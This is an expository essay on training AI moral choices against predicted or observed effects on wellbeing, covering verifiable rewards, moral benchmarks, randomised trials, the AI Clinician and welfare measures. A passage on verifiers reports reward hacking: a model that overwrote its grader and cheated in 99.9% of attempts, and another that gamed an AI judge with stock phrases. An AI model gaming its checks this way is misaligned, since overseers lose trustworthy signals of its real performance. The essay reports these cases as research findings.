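# Using predicted effects on wellbeing to check and train the moral choices of AI systems

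## Why moral training has no win condition, and what an outcome check would add

Programs that play Go or solve mathematics problems can learn from results that nobody disputes, such as whether the player won or the answer was right. Moral choices don't produce such results, so developers use opinions from people or other AI systems instead. An outcome check is one possible replacement for those opinions in training AI systems to make better moral choices. It would compare the effect of a choice on people's wellbeing with the effect the alternative would have had, using facts about how people's lives go afterwards or forecasts of those facts.

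### Learning from a win

Reinforcement learning is a branch of AI in which a program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and changes slightly so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The reward comes without an explanation, and a program rewarded for the wrong thing learns it as readily as it would the right thing. What the program learns therefore depends heavily on where the reward comes from.

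A board game has a win condition, a rule fixed in advance that settles beyond dispute whether an attempt succeeded. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program of 2017, started from random play and improved by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced it, shows that the program started with little more than the rules of the game, apart from a few details of encoding and tuning. AlphaZero used the rules to work out which positions would follow from a sequence of moves, to tell when a game was over, and to score the result. The designers had also settled the awkward cases beforehand. For example, a chess game that ran past a maximum length counted as a draw.

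The program learns in a loop. It searches ahead from a position and finds better moves than its neural network would have picked alone, those moves become training examples for the network, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), this also puts the examples in a sensible order, from easy to hard. The loop needs an enormous number of games, but nobody has to grade them. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that in chess, the program passed human level after about 20 million games, or four hours of training, and beat Stockfish, then the best chess program, after about 44 million.

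### Verifiers for language models

Some language model tasks have a close substitute for a win condition, called a verifier. A verifier is any procedure that scores an answer as right or wrong reliably enough to train on. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as training against automatically checkable signals rather than a model of human preferences. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of RLVR and describes the main kinds of verifier. An answer checker compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key. A unit test runs code on a known input and checks for the expected output. Lean, a proof checker, tests whether a formal proof establishes its conclusion. Some verifiers are language models that compare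 an answer with a reference.

A single training step shows how much rests on the verdict. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, say eight, and the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The algorithm has no standard for a good answer other than the verifier, so it also reinforces wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

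Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* offers a rule of thumb: the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Four properties mostly explain why such tasks are easier to train on. The standard of success is fixed in advance, so nobody can redefine it after seeing the attempt. Checking an attempt takes little time or effort. The learner can try the same problem a thousand times, and the same answer will always earn the same score. Finally, the learner can change the verdict only by succeeding.

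Training goes badly wrong when the last of these fails. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model that could overwrite its grading program ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems on the first try. A model can also exploit a verifier without tampering with it. In another experiment, the verifier was an AI judge that favored certain opening phrases, and after training 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than the error rate, because random errors mostly slow learning down, while errors that the model can trigger at will may ruin it.

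Ordinary verifiers also make mistakes, and AI judges make the more dangerous kind, accepting wrong answers. On one standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones, while a language model doing the same job had a false-positive rate of 33.6%. Even Lean can check only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement captures the problem someone meant to solve.

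### What moral training uses instead

Most moral questions have no answer key, but researchers often proceed as if they did. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compare the model's judgments with a reference standard, usually the opinions of crowd workers or experts. They object that where people reasonably disagree, there is often no single correct answer to use as a standard.

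*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds of reward. For mathematics, software compares the model's answer symbolically with the known solution, and the reward is +2.5 if they match and −1 if they do not. For moral questions, the model in training reads the answer together with some ethical criteria and classifies it, yes or no. The reward is +2.5 for a confident yes, −1 for a detected violation, and −0.5 for anything in between. The moral reward has a similar scale to the mathematical one, but it depends on the probability that the model itself assigns to the word "yes", not on a match with a known solution.

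*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful attempt to apply verifiable-reward methods to moral reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained on *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral dilemmas, each with a rubric of weighted criteria written by human experts. A criterion might be whether the answer considers everyone affected, or whether it gives harmful advice. The reward is the weighted share of desirable criteria that an answer meets minus the weighted share of undesirable ones it meets, so it runs from −1 to 1. The benchmark uses GPT-5 to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. That was too slow and expensive for training, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate GPT-5's decisions. The small model agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the benchmark's everyday dilemmas and 69% of the time on its questions about particular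 ethical theories.

The best algorithm raised one model's score on the everyday dilemmas from 0.37 to 0.67 and another's from 0.44 to 0.69. The study mainly asked whether moral training needs algorithms that deliberately preserve a variety of answers. It found that it does not, as an algorithm of that type reached only 0.60 and 0.61. High-scoring moral answers also resembled one another more than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems did. In one dilemma, a fashion blogger has to choose between a dishonest good review and a damaged career. Six sampled answers from three differently trained models all recommended much the same compromise, which was to write a tactful but truthful review and speak privately with the brand.

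Zhang and colleagues suggest that good moral reasoning clusters around a limited set of acceptable approaches. That may be true, but a rubric that rewards naming the stakeholders, listing pros and cons and giving a practical recommendation would produce the same clustering either way. They limit their conclusion to the current way of building the reward, which seems right.

"Verifiable" here means that the small judge can check whether an answer contains what the rubric asks for, roughly as GPT-5 would have done. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) aptly calls such scores "semi-verifiable rewards" and cautions that agreement with a better judge does not establish correctness. Unlike the rules that define checkmate, the rubrics are also open to dispute. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) found that 44% of MoReBench's human-written rubrics break the benchmark's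 own requirement of generality. When they rewrote those rubrics to comply, models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average, with no change to the models' answers.

In another study, part of the reward comes from an AI judge with no human-written rubric for each case. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, had language models play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The reward was the game payoff plus half of a score from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rated the player's moral reasoning from 0 to 4. The rating considered the reasoning's fit with a duty-based ethics, its quality, whether it supported the action taken, and whether the player seemed to be gaming the assessment. Singh says he did not validate the judge against human moral judgments.

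After training on the scores, the largest model kept to ethical choices much better under hostile prompts designed to make it abandon them. A control model given random numbers from the same range showed no such gain, which suggests that the scores carried some information. But the model trained on the real scores also became less accurate on ETHICS, a benchmark of simple moral questions with human-labelled answers, falling from 78% to about 67%. Singh attributes the drop to changed judgments and rules out garbled output.

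One measure improved and another got worse, and it is unclear which a developer should trust. This problem would not arise in Go, where a program that wins more games is a better player. Here the ratings of ethical behaviour under pressure came from a single research group, the training scores from an unvalidated judge, and the benchmark labels from people who may have been wrong. Singh notes that a model could drift towards the moral leanings of its judge, and that an unvalidated judge's scores would not reveal the drift.

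The problem is worse when the same model is both judge and learner. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a model write competing arguments about each of 156 dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels, compare the arguments in pairs, and learn from its own preferences. The model became more decisive. On ambiguous cases, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% after. But its tendency to side with whoever was telling the story hardly changed (45.3% before, 44.0% after), and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

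The same study shows the limits of formal verification in ethics. A logic solver confirmed, for each dilemma as the researchers had encoded it, that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. The encoding could not express that one duty outweighs the other, which is what anyone facing the dilemma wants to know, so De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had to leave that decision to the judge.

### The proposal

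All these moral scores are based on words, whether an argument, a rationale or a piece of advice. The only exception is the payoff in Singh's game, which counts the player's points and doesn't measure whether anyone is better off. An outcome check would score a choice by its effects on people.

The idea draws on consequentialism, the family of moral views on which the right act is the one with the best consequences. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) adds that "best" is relative to a theory of value (what makes an outcome good) and a scope of moral concern (whose outcomes count). The proposal's theory of value is based on welfare, or wellbeing, meaning how well a life is going for the one who lives it. Welfare can't be observed directly, so it needs a recorded proxy, such as people's ratings of their life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

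Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to spend a fixed sum on home visits to isolated pensioners or on cheaper bus fares. In the observed form of the check, the city tries each policy in randomly chosen districts, asks residents a year later how satisfied they are with their lives, and compares the averages. In the predicted form, a world model, which predicts how a situation will develop after an action, forecasts the average under each policy, and the difference between the two forecasts is the score. The world model may be a language model. The rules of its game gave AlphaZero a perfect world model, but no comparable model exists for the effects of home visits or bus fares.

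Reduced to its steps, the argument for training on such scores is short:

1. The right choice is the one, among those available, that most improves welfare.
2. We can predict the effects of choices on welfare, and check those predictions against what happens.
3. Therefore we can score moral choices, and so train on the scores.

The first premise is a moral claim. It is a bridging premise, linking a finding about welfare to a verdict about what someone ought to do, and no survey of residents could establish it. The second premise is empirical, and research on whether language models can forecast treatment effects (the average differences that interventions make) is directly relevant to it. Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion falls short of a win condition. Each district gets only one of the two policies, so we can only estimate what would have happened under the other, and the error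 in that estimate carries over into the score.

Like a verifier, both forms of the check can be fixed in advance, provided that someone writes down the measure and the horizon (the length of time over which effects count) before looking at the results. The observed check is also largely independent of the learner, because a persuasive paragraph from the AI system does not make a lonely pensioner less lonely. But it is not cheap or repeatable in the way a game is. Each result takes a year, and AlphaZero needed results from millions of games.

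Using predicted outcomes makes the check fast again, but it may no longer be independent, because the score once again comes from a model. A learner may discover choices that the model wrongly forecasts to be good. Designers can also deceive themselves. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which proposes that AI systems use a world model to choose actions, warns that the way people build such models could produce "convenient" but inaccurate ones and lead to wishful thinking.

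I think a check based on predicted outcomes differs from other AI judges in an important way, because its forecasts can be tested. If a world model predicts that home visits will raise life satisfaction by 0.3 points within a year, somebody can wait a year and measure the result. A score of 3 out of 4 for moral reasoning can't be tested this way, because it doesn't predict anything. Developers could train on forecasts, compare a sample of them with observed results, and correct the model where it fails. Related ideas already exist in work on training with simulated hindsight and in the "Era of Experience" proposal to have AI systems learn from the consequences of their actions.

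Critics contest the proposal on three points. The first is the measure, because philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Hedonists hold that it consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concedes that we may never know whether they are right. Defenders of the capability approach would instead look at what people are able to do and be. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* compares its proposal to the capability approach, since it would have AI systems manage people's power to reach their goals. If home visits do more for life satisfaction and cheaper buses do more for what residents are able to do, whoever picks the measure determines which policy ranks higher.

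Deciding how far ahead to count effects raises a similar difficulty. A chess game ends with a final result, but the effects of a choice continue and can switch between good and bad, so whoever sets a cut-off has to decide which effects to ignore. For example, a policy that makes residents happier this year may leave the city unable to pay for their care in ten years.

A final objection is that welfare leaves out some of what matters morally. Many people believe it can be wrong to lie or break a promise even when everyone would end up happier. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* contrasts consequentialism with a duty-based ethics that forbids treating a person merely as a means to others' goals. A critic who holds this kind of view can accept every forecast and survey result and still reject the verdict, because they dispute the first premise.

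## Stating a moral choice so that its outcome can be checked

A moral claim can be checked against its outcome if it specifies five things: the options being compared, the people whose welfare counts, how their welfare is measured, the time horizon, and the predicted difference between the options, with an uncertainty range. Someone has to fix all five before the results come in. Most moral advice can't be checked this way. "Put your family first," for example, gives no alternative, date or measure, so no later event could show that it was bad advice.

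### One dilemma, rewritten

Suppose a friend has a secure job that bores her, and she asks whether to leave it. An adviser, human or AI, could say something sensible about security and something equally sensible about not wasting one's life. As a checkable claim, with invented numbers, the advice might look like this:

> If the adviser recommends resigning within three months rather than staying at least another year, then two years later people in the friend's position will rate their life satisfaction an average of 0.1 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The adviser is 90% confident that the true difference is between −0.1 and +0.3.

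The predicted difference is small because the adviser controls only the advice. If leaving the job raises life satisfaction by 0.5 points, and the advice raises the chance of leaving from 30% to 50%, then the advice raises expected life satisfaction by 20% of 0.5, or 0.1 points.

| Part | In this dilemma | Empirical or moral? |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Recommend resigning within three months, or staying another year | What she could do is empirical; which options deserve comparison is a stipulation |
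| People | The friend alone | Who feels the effects is empirical; who counts is moral |
| Measure | Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | Moral, since it stands for what makes a life go well |
| Horizon | Two years | Moral, since it decides which effects to ignore |
| Predicted difference | +0.1, probably between −0.1 and +0.3 | Empirical |
| Verdict | Recommend whichever option scores higher | Moral: this is the bridging premise |

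Only the predicted difference is a matter of fact, and the stipulations can reverse the verdict even when the facts stay the same. If the friend gains 0.1 points but her partner, who now worries about the mortgage, loses 0.2, the advice is good if only she counts and bad if they both do. The list of options matters as much. Looking for a better job while keeping the present one might be better than the other two options, but a check that leaves it out could not reveal this. Later sections discuss the disputes over welfare scales and late effects.

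### What one outcome can show

Suppose the friend resigns, and two years later she rates her life at 8. That rating is very little evidence about whether the advice was good, because we would need to compare it with the rating she would have given had she stayed, which nobody can observe. Perhaps she would have been promoted and rated her life at 9, or perhaps the firm would have closed.

Life-satisfaction ratings vary a great deal between people for reasons unrelated to any one decision, so a system that drew lessons from single cases would learn almost entirely from noise. Suppose ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the better advice raises them by 0.1 points on average. If we then pick one person who got the better advice and one who got the worse, the first will have the higher rating only about 51.4% of the time.

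Comparing many people who resigned with many who stayed does not fix this, because it mixes the effect of resigning with the effects of whatever led people to resign. People who resign may have more savings or a better offer waiting, and they might have been happier in any case.

### Jackson's three drugs

Even someone who could see every counterfactual outcome would have to decide how to score what they saw. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) describes a case that shows how badly this scoring can go wrong. A doctor is treating a patient with a mild skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without quite curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which.

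Suppose partial relief is worth +8, a cure +10 and death −100. Drug A is certain to give partial relief, so its value is +8. Drugs B and C each have an even chance of curing or killing the patient, so the average value of each is half of 10 plus half of −100, or −45. A is the obvious choice, but it is never the best option in hindsight, because whichever of B and C is the cure would have done better.

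| Drug | Average welfare | How often it is the best in hindsight | Average shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | Never | 2 |
| B | −45 | Half the time | 55 |
| C | −45 | Half the time | 55 |

If developers gave a reward of 1 for the option that turned out best and 0 for any other, as they do for right and wrong answers in mathematics, drug A would earn 0 and drug B would earn 0.5 on average. Training would then push the system towards B, which kills half its patients. A pass or fail is all there is to record about a final answer in mathematics, but here it would give the same 0 to an outcome 2 points short of a cure and to one 110 points short.

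Using hindsight does no harm as long as the score records how far each outcome falls short of the best one. The last column of the table is 10 minus average welfare, so it ranks the drugs in the same order as average welfare does. It also shows the value of better information. A laboratory test that identified the cure would improve on drug A by 2 points, and a doctor who could have ordered the test for free and didn't has made a mistake that can't be seen from the choice of A alone.

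An outcome check should score a choice by the welfare it produces, averaged over the possibilities the chooser could not tell apart at the time. This requires a record of what the chooser knew, because prescribing a drug can be right for a pharmacist who knows it is the cure but wrong for one who doesn't.

Feldman, a philosopher who uses Jackson's example, argues that utilitarians can't escape the charge of impracticality by moving from actual utility to expected utility, the probability-weighted average of possible outcomes. The same worry applies to outcome checks. Jackson tells us the odds are even, but an adviser who doesn't know what will happen to the friend may not know how likely each possibility is either.

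Observed averages don't always supply the missing odds either, because disasters may be too rare to appear in the data. A drug might give +10 to 999 patients in 1,000 and −10,000 to the other one. Its true average is slightly below zero, far worse than drug A. But a check on 500 patients would have about a 61% chance of including no disaster, and the drug's observed average would then be +10.

### Randomised comparison and its price

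The standard remedy for the missing counterfactual is to assign the options at random. If coin tosses divide people into two large groups, the groups will be alike on average in savings, temperament, job offers and even characteristics that nobody has thought to measure. Researchers can then use each group's outcomes to estimate what would have happened to the other group if it had received the other option.

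In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Levitt (2021) did this with choices very like the friend's. People who had made a major change reported being much happier than people who had not, but Levitt points out that the change may not have been the cause. So he invited undecided people to toss a coin. According to *Randomised experiment*, a summary by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, 22,500 people did so, and Levitt asked them two and six months later whether they had made the change and how happy they were out of 10. For important decisions such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, Levitt found that people whose coin toss came up for change were more likely to make the change and were happier six months later.

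That is evidence in favour of the friend leaving, but it comes from volunteers who were undecided enough to consult a coin. If she has a good reason to stay, such as a sick child whose treatment her employer pays for, the average result for those volunteers is a poor guide for her. Even when a trial finds an average gain, many of the people in it may have been harmed.

Randomisation doesn't remove luck, and only numbers can average it out. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

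people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, so if the options don't differ, researchers will wrongly find a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that four trials in five will detect the predicted difference if it is real. With a standard deviation of 2 and a difference of 0.1 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 4 ÷ 0.01, or about 6,300 people per group.

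Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. If researchers could assign people directly to leave their jobs or stay, they would need to detect an effect of 0.5 points, which takes about 250 people per group. But they can only assign advice, which changes what one person in five does. That reduces the average effect to 0.1 points, so they would need 25 times as many people, or about 6,250 per group. The home visits in the earlier example, with a predicted gain of 0.3 points, would need about 700 people per group, and more if the city assigned whole districts, because neighbours share the same weather, shops and local news.

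Testing one pair of options against each other in the friend's dilemma therefore takes about 12,600 people and two years. Language models may help make such trials more precise, as a later section describes.

### A trial of AI advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has checked a chatbot's personal advice against observed outcomes. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people from across the UK in July 2025 and had each of them talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then a popular OpenAI model. They randomly assigned people to nine groups. In eight groups, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the researchers had told the model to stress safety, to give concrete advice, or to use personal information about the user. The ninth group talked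 about a hobby.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one wellbeing score. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% range for the difference −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower (−0.07 to 0.04). Luettgau and colleagues suspect that chatting about a hobby briefly lifts people's mood, which would explain the early gap.

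The control group was essential, because without it a developer would conclude that the advice worked. Among people who discussed a problem, those who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, by 0.11 at the follow-up, and rated it about one point higher out of five when asked whether it had made them feel better. But the hobby group, which served as the control, showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.17 in wellbeing between people who followed the chatbot's suggestions and people who didn't. People who are ready to change something may both take advice and feel better, or they may report what they think the researchers hope to hear.

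People whose chatbot had personal information about them followed the advice slightly more often than people whose chatbot did not (77.7% against 73.6%). They also scored slightly higher at the follow-up (by 0.05), but they did no better than the hobby group.

Luettgau and colleagues reported a null result from 2,302 people without doing a formal power analysis. With nine equal groups, roughly 250 people talked about hobbies and 2,050 about problems. On a 0–10 scale with a standard deviation of 2, a simple comparison of final ratings between groups of those sizes could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more. The researchers could detect smaller differences because they measured each person's change from their own starting point, which removes much of the variation between people. Their range makes a lasting average benefit above 0.04 on their scale unlikely, but it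 can't exclude a smaller one or one that takes longer than three weeks to appear.

The larger limitation is that the trial compared conversations about problems with conversations about hobbies, and the hobby chatbot also made suggestions, about 0.4 per message. The trial did not randomise the content of the advice, so the results do not show whether it is better to advise a bored employee to leave or to stay. Testing that would require assigning opposite recommendations to people with the same problem.

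A test based on wellbeing would also have to separate how good advice is from how persuasive it is. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that was badly justified. Good advice with a bad justification would therefore have little effect on wellbeing, because few people would act on it.

The trial does give a reason to look at outcomes. To screen out dangerous replies, the researchers had clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors rate sample advice for harm on a five-point scale. The experts' agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, on a statistic where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If professionals can't agree from the text how harmful a piece of advice is, a reward based on their reading will be unreliable too.

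### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is an infection that has begun to damage the organs. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learned its doses from the records of 17,083 admissions, including the patients' outcomes. Every four hours, the system classified a patient into one of 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses. Its designers rewarded survival to 90 days and penalised death, on a scale from −100 to +100.

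This outcome check is close to ideal because death is easy to record, the time horizon is fixed and nearly everyone involved wants the patient to live. Using records from a separate group of hospitals, the researchers estimated the value of the AI's policy at 84.5 and the doctors' policy at 56.9. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the AI would have chosen.

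The AI had treated none of these patients, so the researchers had to use records of what doctors did to estimate how its choices would have turned out. This is called off-policy evaluation. Their version weights each patient's history. At every step, it divides the probability that the AI would have given the recorded treatment by the probability that the doctors would have, then it multiplies these ratios together. Histories that closely match the AI's choices get more weight. If the AI always picks a single treatment in each state, a history gets zero weight once the doctor gives a different one.

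Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* why this leaves so little usable data. Survival is known only at the end, after as many as 20 decisions, so the method needs histories in which the doctors' decisions match the AI's throughout. If doctors chose the AI's preferred treatment half the time at each of 14 steps, only about one history in 16,000 would match, and the estimate would depend on one or two patients. Three of the AI Clinician's designers co-wrote this critique, which appeared some months before their own paper.

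Gottesman and colleagues applied similar methods to a similar set of sepsis patients. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment looks bad in the records, while hardly any records show what happens without it. The algorithm rated minimal treatment favorably because the records contained so few bad results for it. Changing only the random starting point of the step that sorts patients into states produced new recommendations that agreed with the old ones just 26% of the time.

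Forecasts from a model built on the records varied less but were far too optimistic. The model predicted a score of about 70 for the learned policy, although Gottesman and colleagues calculate that a score of 50 on their scale already corresponds to no deaths.

Critics of the AI Clinician, led by Jeter, found in a reanalysis that a policy of giving no drugs to anyone usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that to score this policy, the method discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves the healthiest. They added that the AI could not benefit from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give, and that they had barred it from choosing treatments that doctors almost never used.

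The reply explains the absurd score but also concedes that the method can rank a policy above the doctors because of which patients remain in the sample. The AI prescribes plenty of drugs, so it doesn't share the no-drug policy's advantage, but it may have a different one. For instance, doctors may find it easier to give textbook doses to straightforward patients, who would survive more often whatever the dose.

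Komorowski and colleagues also report that their model of patients predicted 22.47% mortality, close to the actual 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the treatments doctors usually give. A world model can reproduce the past almost exactly and still be wrong about the effects of choices that nobody made. The designers described the system as "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses and said it needed testing on current patients.

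That testing has not gone far. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is a protocol for a "passive evaluation" of the system in working hospitals. A second study, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), was to run it in real time with an estimated 64 participants, but its registry entry, dated February 2023, lists its status as unknown. Neither design includes random assignment, so neither study could show whether the system's advice saves lives. Other researchers have studied the doctors, including how they respond to the system's recommendations. One of these studies, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), notes that reliable benchmarks are still hard to establish, even for the system's successors.

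Randomised trials can test whether AI improves outcomes in sepsis care, as well as compliance with treatment standards. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* reports a trial in which some emergency physicians received AI feedback on how well they had followed a US treatment standard and others did not. Compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, as Clinical Trials Arena reports, but deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The trial had 301 patients, and detecting a fall in mortality from 22.5% to 20% would take about 4,200 per group, so it was too small to tell whether the feedback saved lives.

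Even survival, a widely accepted measure of success in medicine, is a moral choice of target. In 2019 the AI Clinician's designers preferred it to short-term targets because treatments that improve a patient's blood pressure can make death more likely later. Komorowski, the system's first author, took a different view in 2026. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, he, Rincon and colleagues argue that sepsis is the natural end of life for some frail patients, and that systems trained to treat every death as a failure will favour aggressive care that prolongs suffering. More survival data could not settle whether survival is the right target for these patients, because that is a moral question.

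### Choices that nobody could randomise

Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how much was at stake in the advice people received, which they say would be "ethically very challenging". This difficulty is general, because research ethics normally allows random assignment only when informed people are unsure which option is better. No ethics committee would approve a study that measured the effect on welfare by assigning judges to convict innocent people or parents to neglect their children.

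This is right, but it means that randomised checks are available mainly for choices that people already regard as open, and people can be certain and still be wrong. Many doctors once hid cancer diagnoses from their patients out of kindness. Those who were certain that telling the truth would be cruel would have had a moral reason to refuse a trial that might have shown they were wrong.

Some choices rule out randomisation for other reasons. A country deciding whether to go to war has no identical country to serve as a control group. A couple deciding whether to have a child can't compare the child's welfare under the two options, because the child exists under only one of them. And a person who lets a coin decide whether to keep a promise has stopped treating it as a promise, so a randomised trial of promise-keeping would measure the effects of something else.

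People are occasionally assigned at random in ways that researchers are not allowed to assign them. When a government drafts soldiers by lottery, for example, economists can compare the people who were picked with those who were not. Where no such random assignment has happened, an outcome check has to rely on a forecast or on past records, which bring the same problems as the sepsis data.

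## Choosing a measure of welfare

Philosophers usually sort accounts of what makes a life go well into three families, and each suggests a different measure for an outcome check. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and suffering count, so they would measure how people feel from moment to moment. Preference theorists hold that a life goes well when people get what they want, so they would look at what people choose, or would choose if they knew the facts. Objective-list theorists hold that certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and health, improve a life whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. They would check how many of these goods a person has.

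### A false friend

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in a tank, plugged into the machine, might believe she was writing a great novel. If the machine works, a hedonist has to say she is better off plugged in. Many readers think she is not, because she wanted to write a novel rather than just feel as if she were writing one, and because she has no real achievements or friends.

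A city could face a small version of this choice. Instead of paying for home visits, it could give a lonely pensioner a telephone companion called Ruth, a chatbot that the pensioner believes is a retired nurse. Ruth is available all day and never gets bored, and we assume the calls lift the pensioner's mood more than a weekly visit would.

| Account | What improves her life | Measure it suggests | Better option |
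|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasant experience | Reports of mood through the day | Ruth |
| Preference satisfaction | Getting what she wants, which is a human friend | What she would choose if she knew the facts | Home visits |
| Objective list | Friendship and knowledge, among other goods | A checklist of those goods | Home visits |

A survey could not reveal that Ruth is being deceived. She thinks she has a friend, so she would probably report high life satisfaction and a good mood. An outcome check based on her answers would therefore reward the deception. A hedonist could accept this result, at least if Ruth never finds out, but others would conclude that the measure had failed.

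Nozick's experience machine doesn't refute hedonism. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine that they were already living in such a machine, and many chose to stay. They may have been attached to the life they knew rather than to reality, and the same attachment may explain why people refuse to plug in.

Preference theories work poorly for people who have adapted to deprivation, as the economist Amartya Sen argued. A woman whose family never let her go to school may have no wish to read. Teaching her would satisfy no preference she has now, and it might make her less satisfied with her life by showing her what she had missed. The lessons are still good for her under an objective list that includes literacy. But someone else wrote the list, and she may reasonably ask why their opinion of her life should count for more than her own.

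### The measures in use

Governments mostly measure welfare by asking people about it. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) describes four questions that Britain's statistics office asks people every year. People rate from 0 to 10 how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they find the things they do, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday.

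Life satisfaction doesn't fit neatly into any of the three families. It is a judgment rather than a feeling, so a contented person with high ambitions might give a low score. As with a preference measure, people apply their own standards, and it has the same weakness, since people with low expectations may be satisfied with little.

A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. The Treasury values it at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, according to *Measuring life satisfaction*, a guide from the housing charity HACT. *Social impact made simpler* states that these are 2019 prices. If home visits raised the life satisfaction of 1,000 pensioners by 0.3 points for a year, they would produce 300 WELLBYs, worth about £3.9 million.

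HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that the top of the range comes from research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction. Officials set the bottom to match the value the government already gave to a quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

A QALY is a year of life in full health. Health economists give each state of health a weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state no better than being dead, so a treatment that raises a patient from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years produces one QALY. In Britain the weights come from members of the public, who say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a state that researchers describe to them. The QALY is therefore a measure of preferences, mostly those of people who have never been in the state. The usual questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, everyday activities,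 pain, and anxiety or depression, but not loneliness. Home visits that cured loneliness and changed nothing else would therefore produce no QALYs.

Converting QALYs into WELLBYs requires choosing a neutral level, the life satisfaction score that counts as equal to being dead. If a healthy person scores 8 and the neutral level is 1, a year of healthy life is worth seven points. Valuing a QALY at £70,000 then makes each point worth £10,000. If the neutral level is 5 instead, a year of healthy life is worth only three points, and saving lives looks much less valuable compared with making people happier. Researchers can use surveys to measure how people rate their lives, but can't easily use them to establish the neutral level.

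The government has not changed the guidance since 2021. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update it. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), she announced no update but said that February's revision of the Green Book, the government's manual for appraising projects, reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing.

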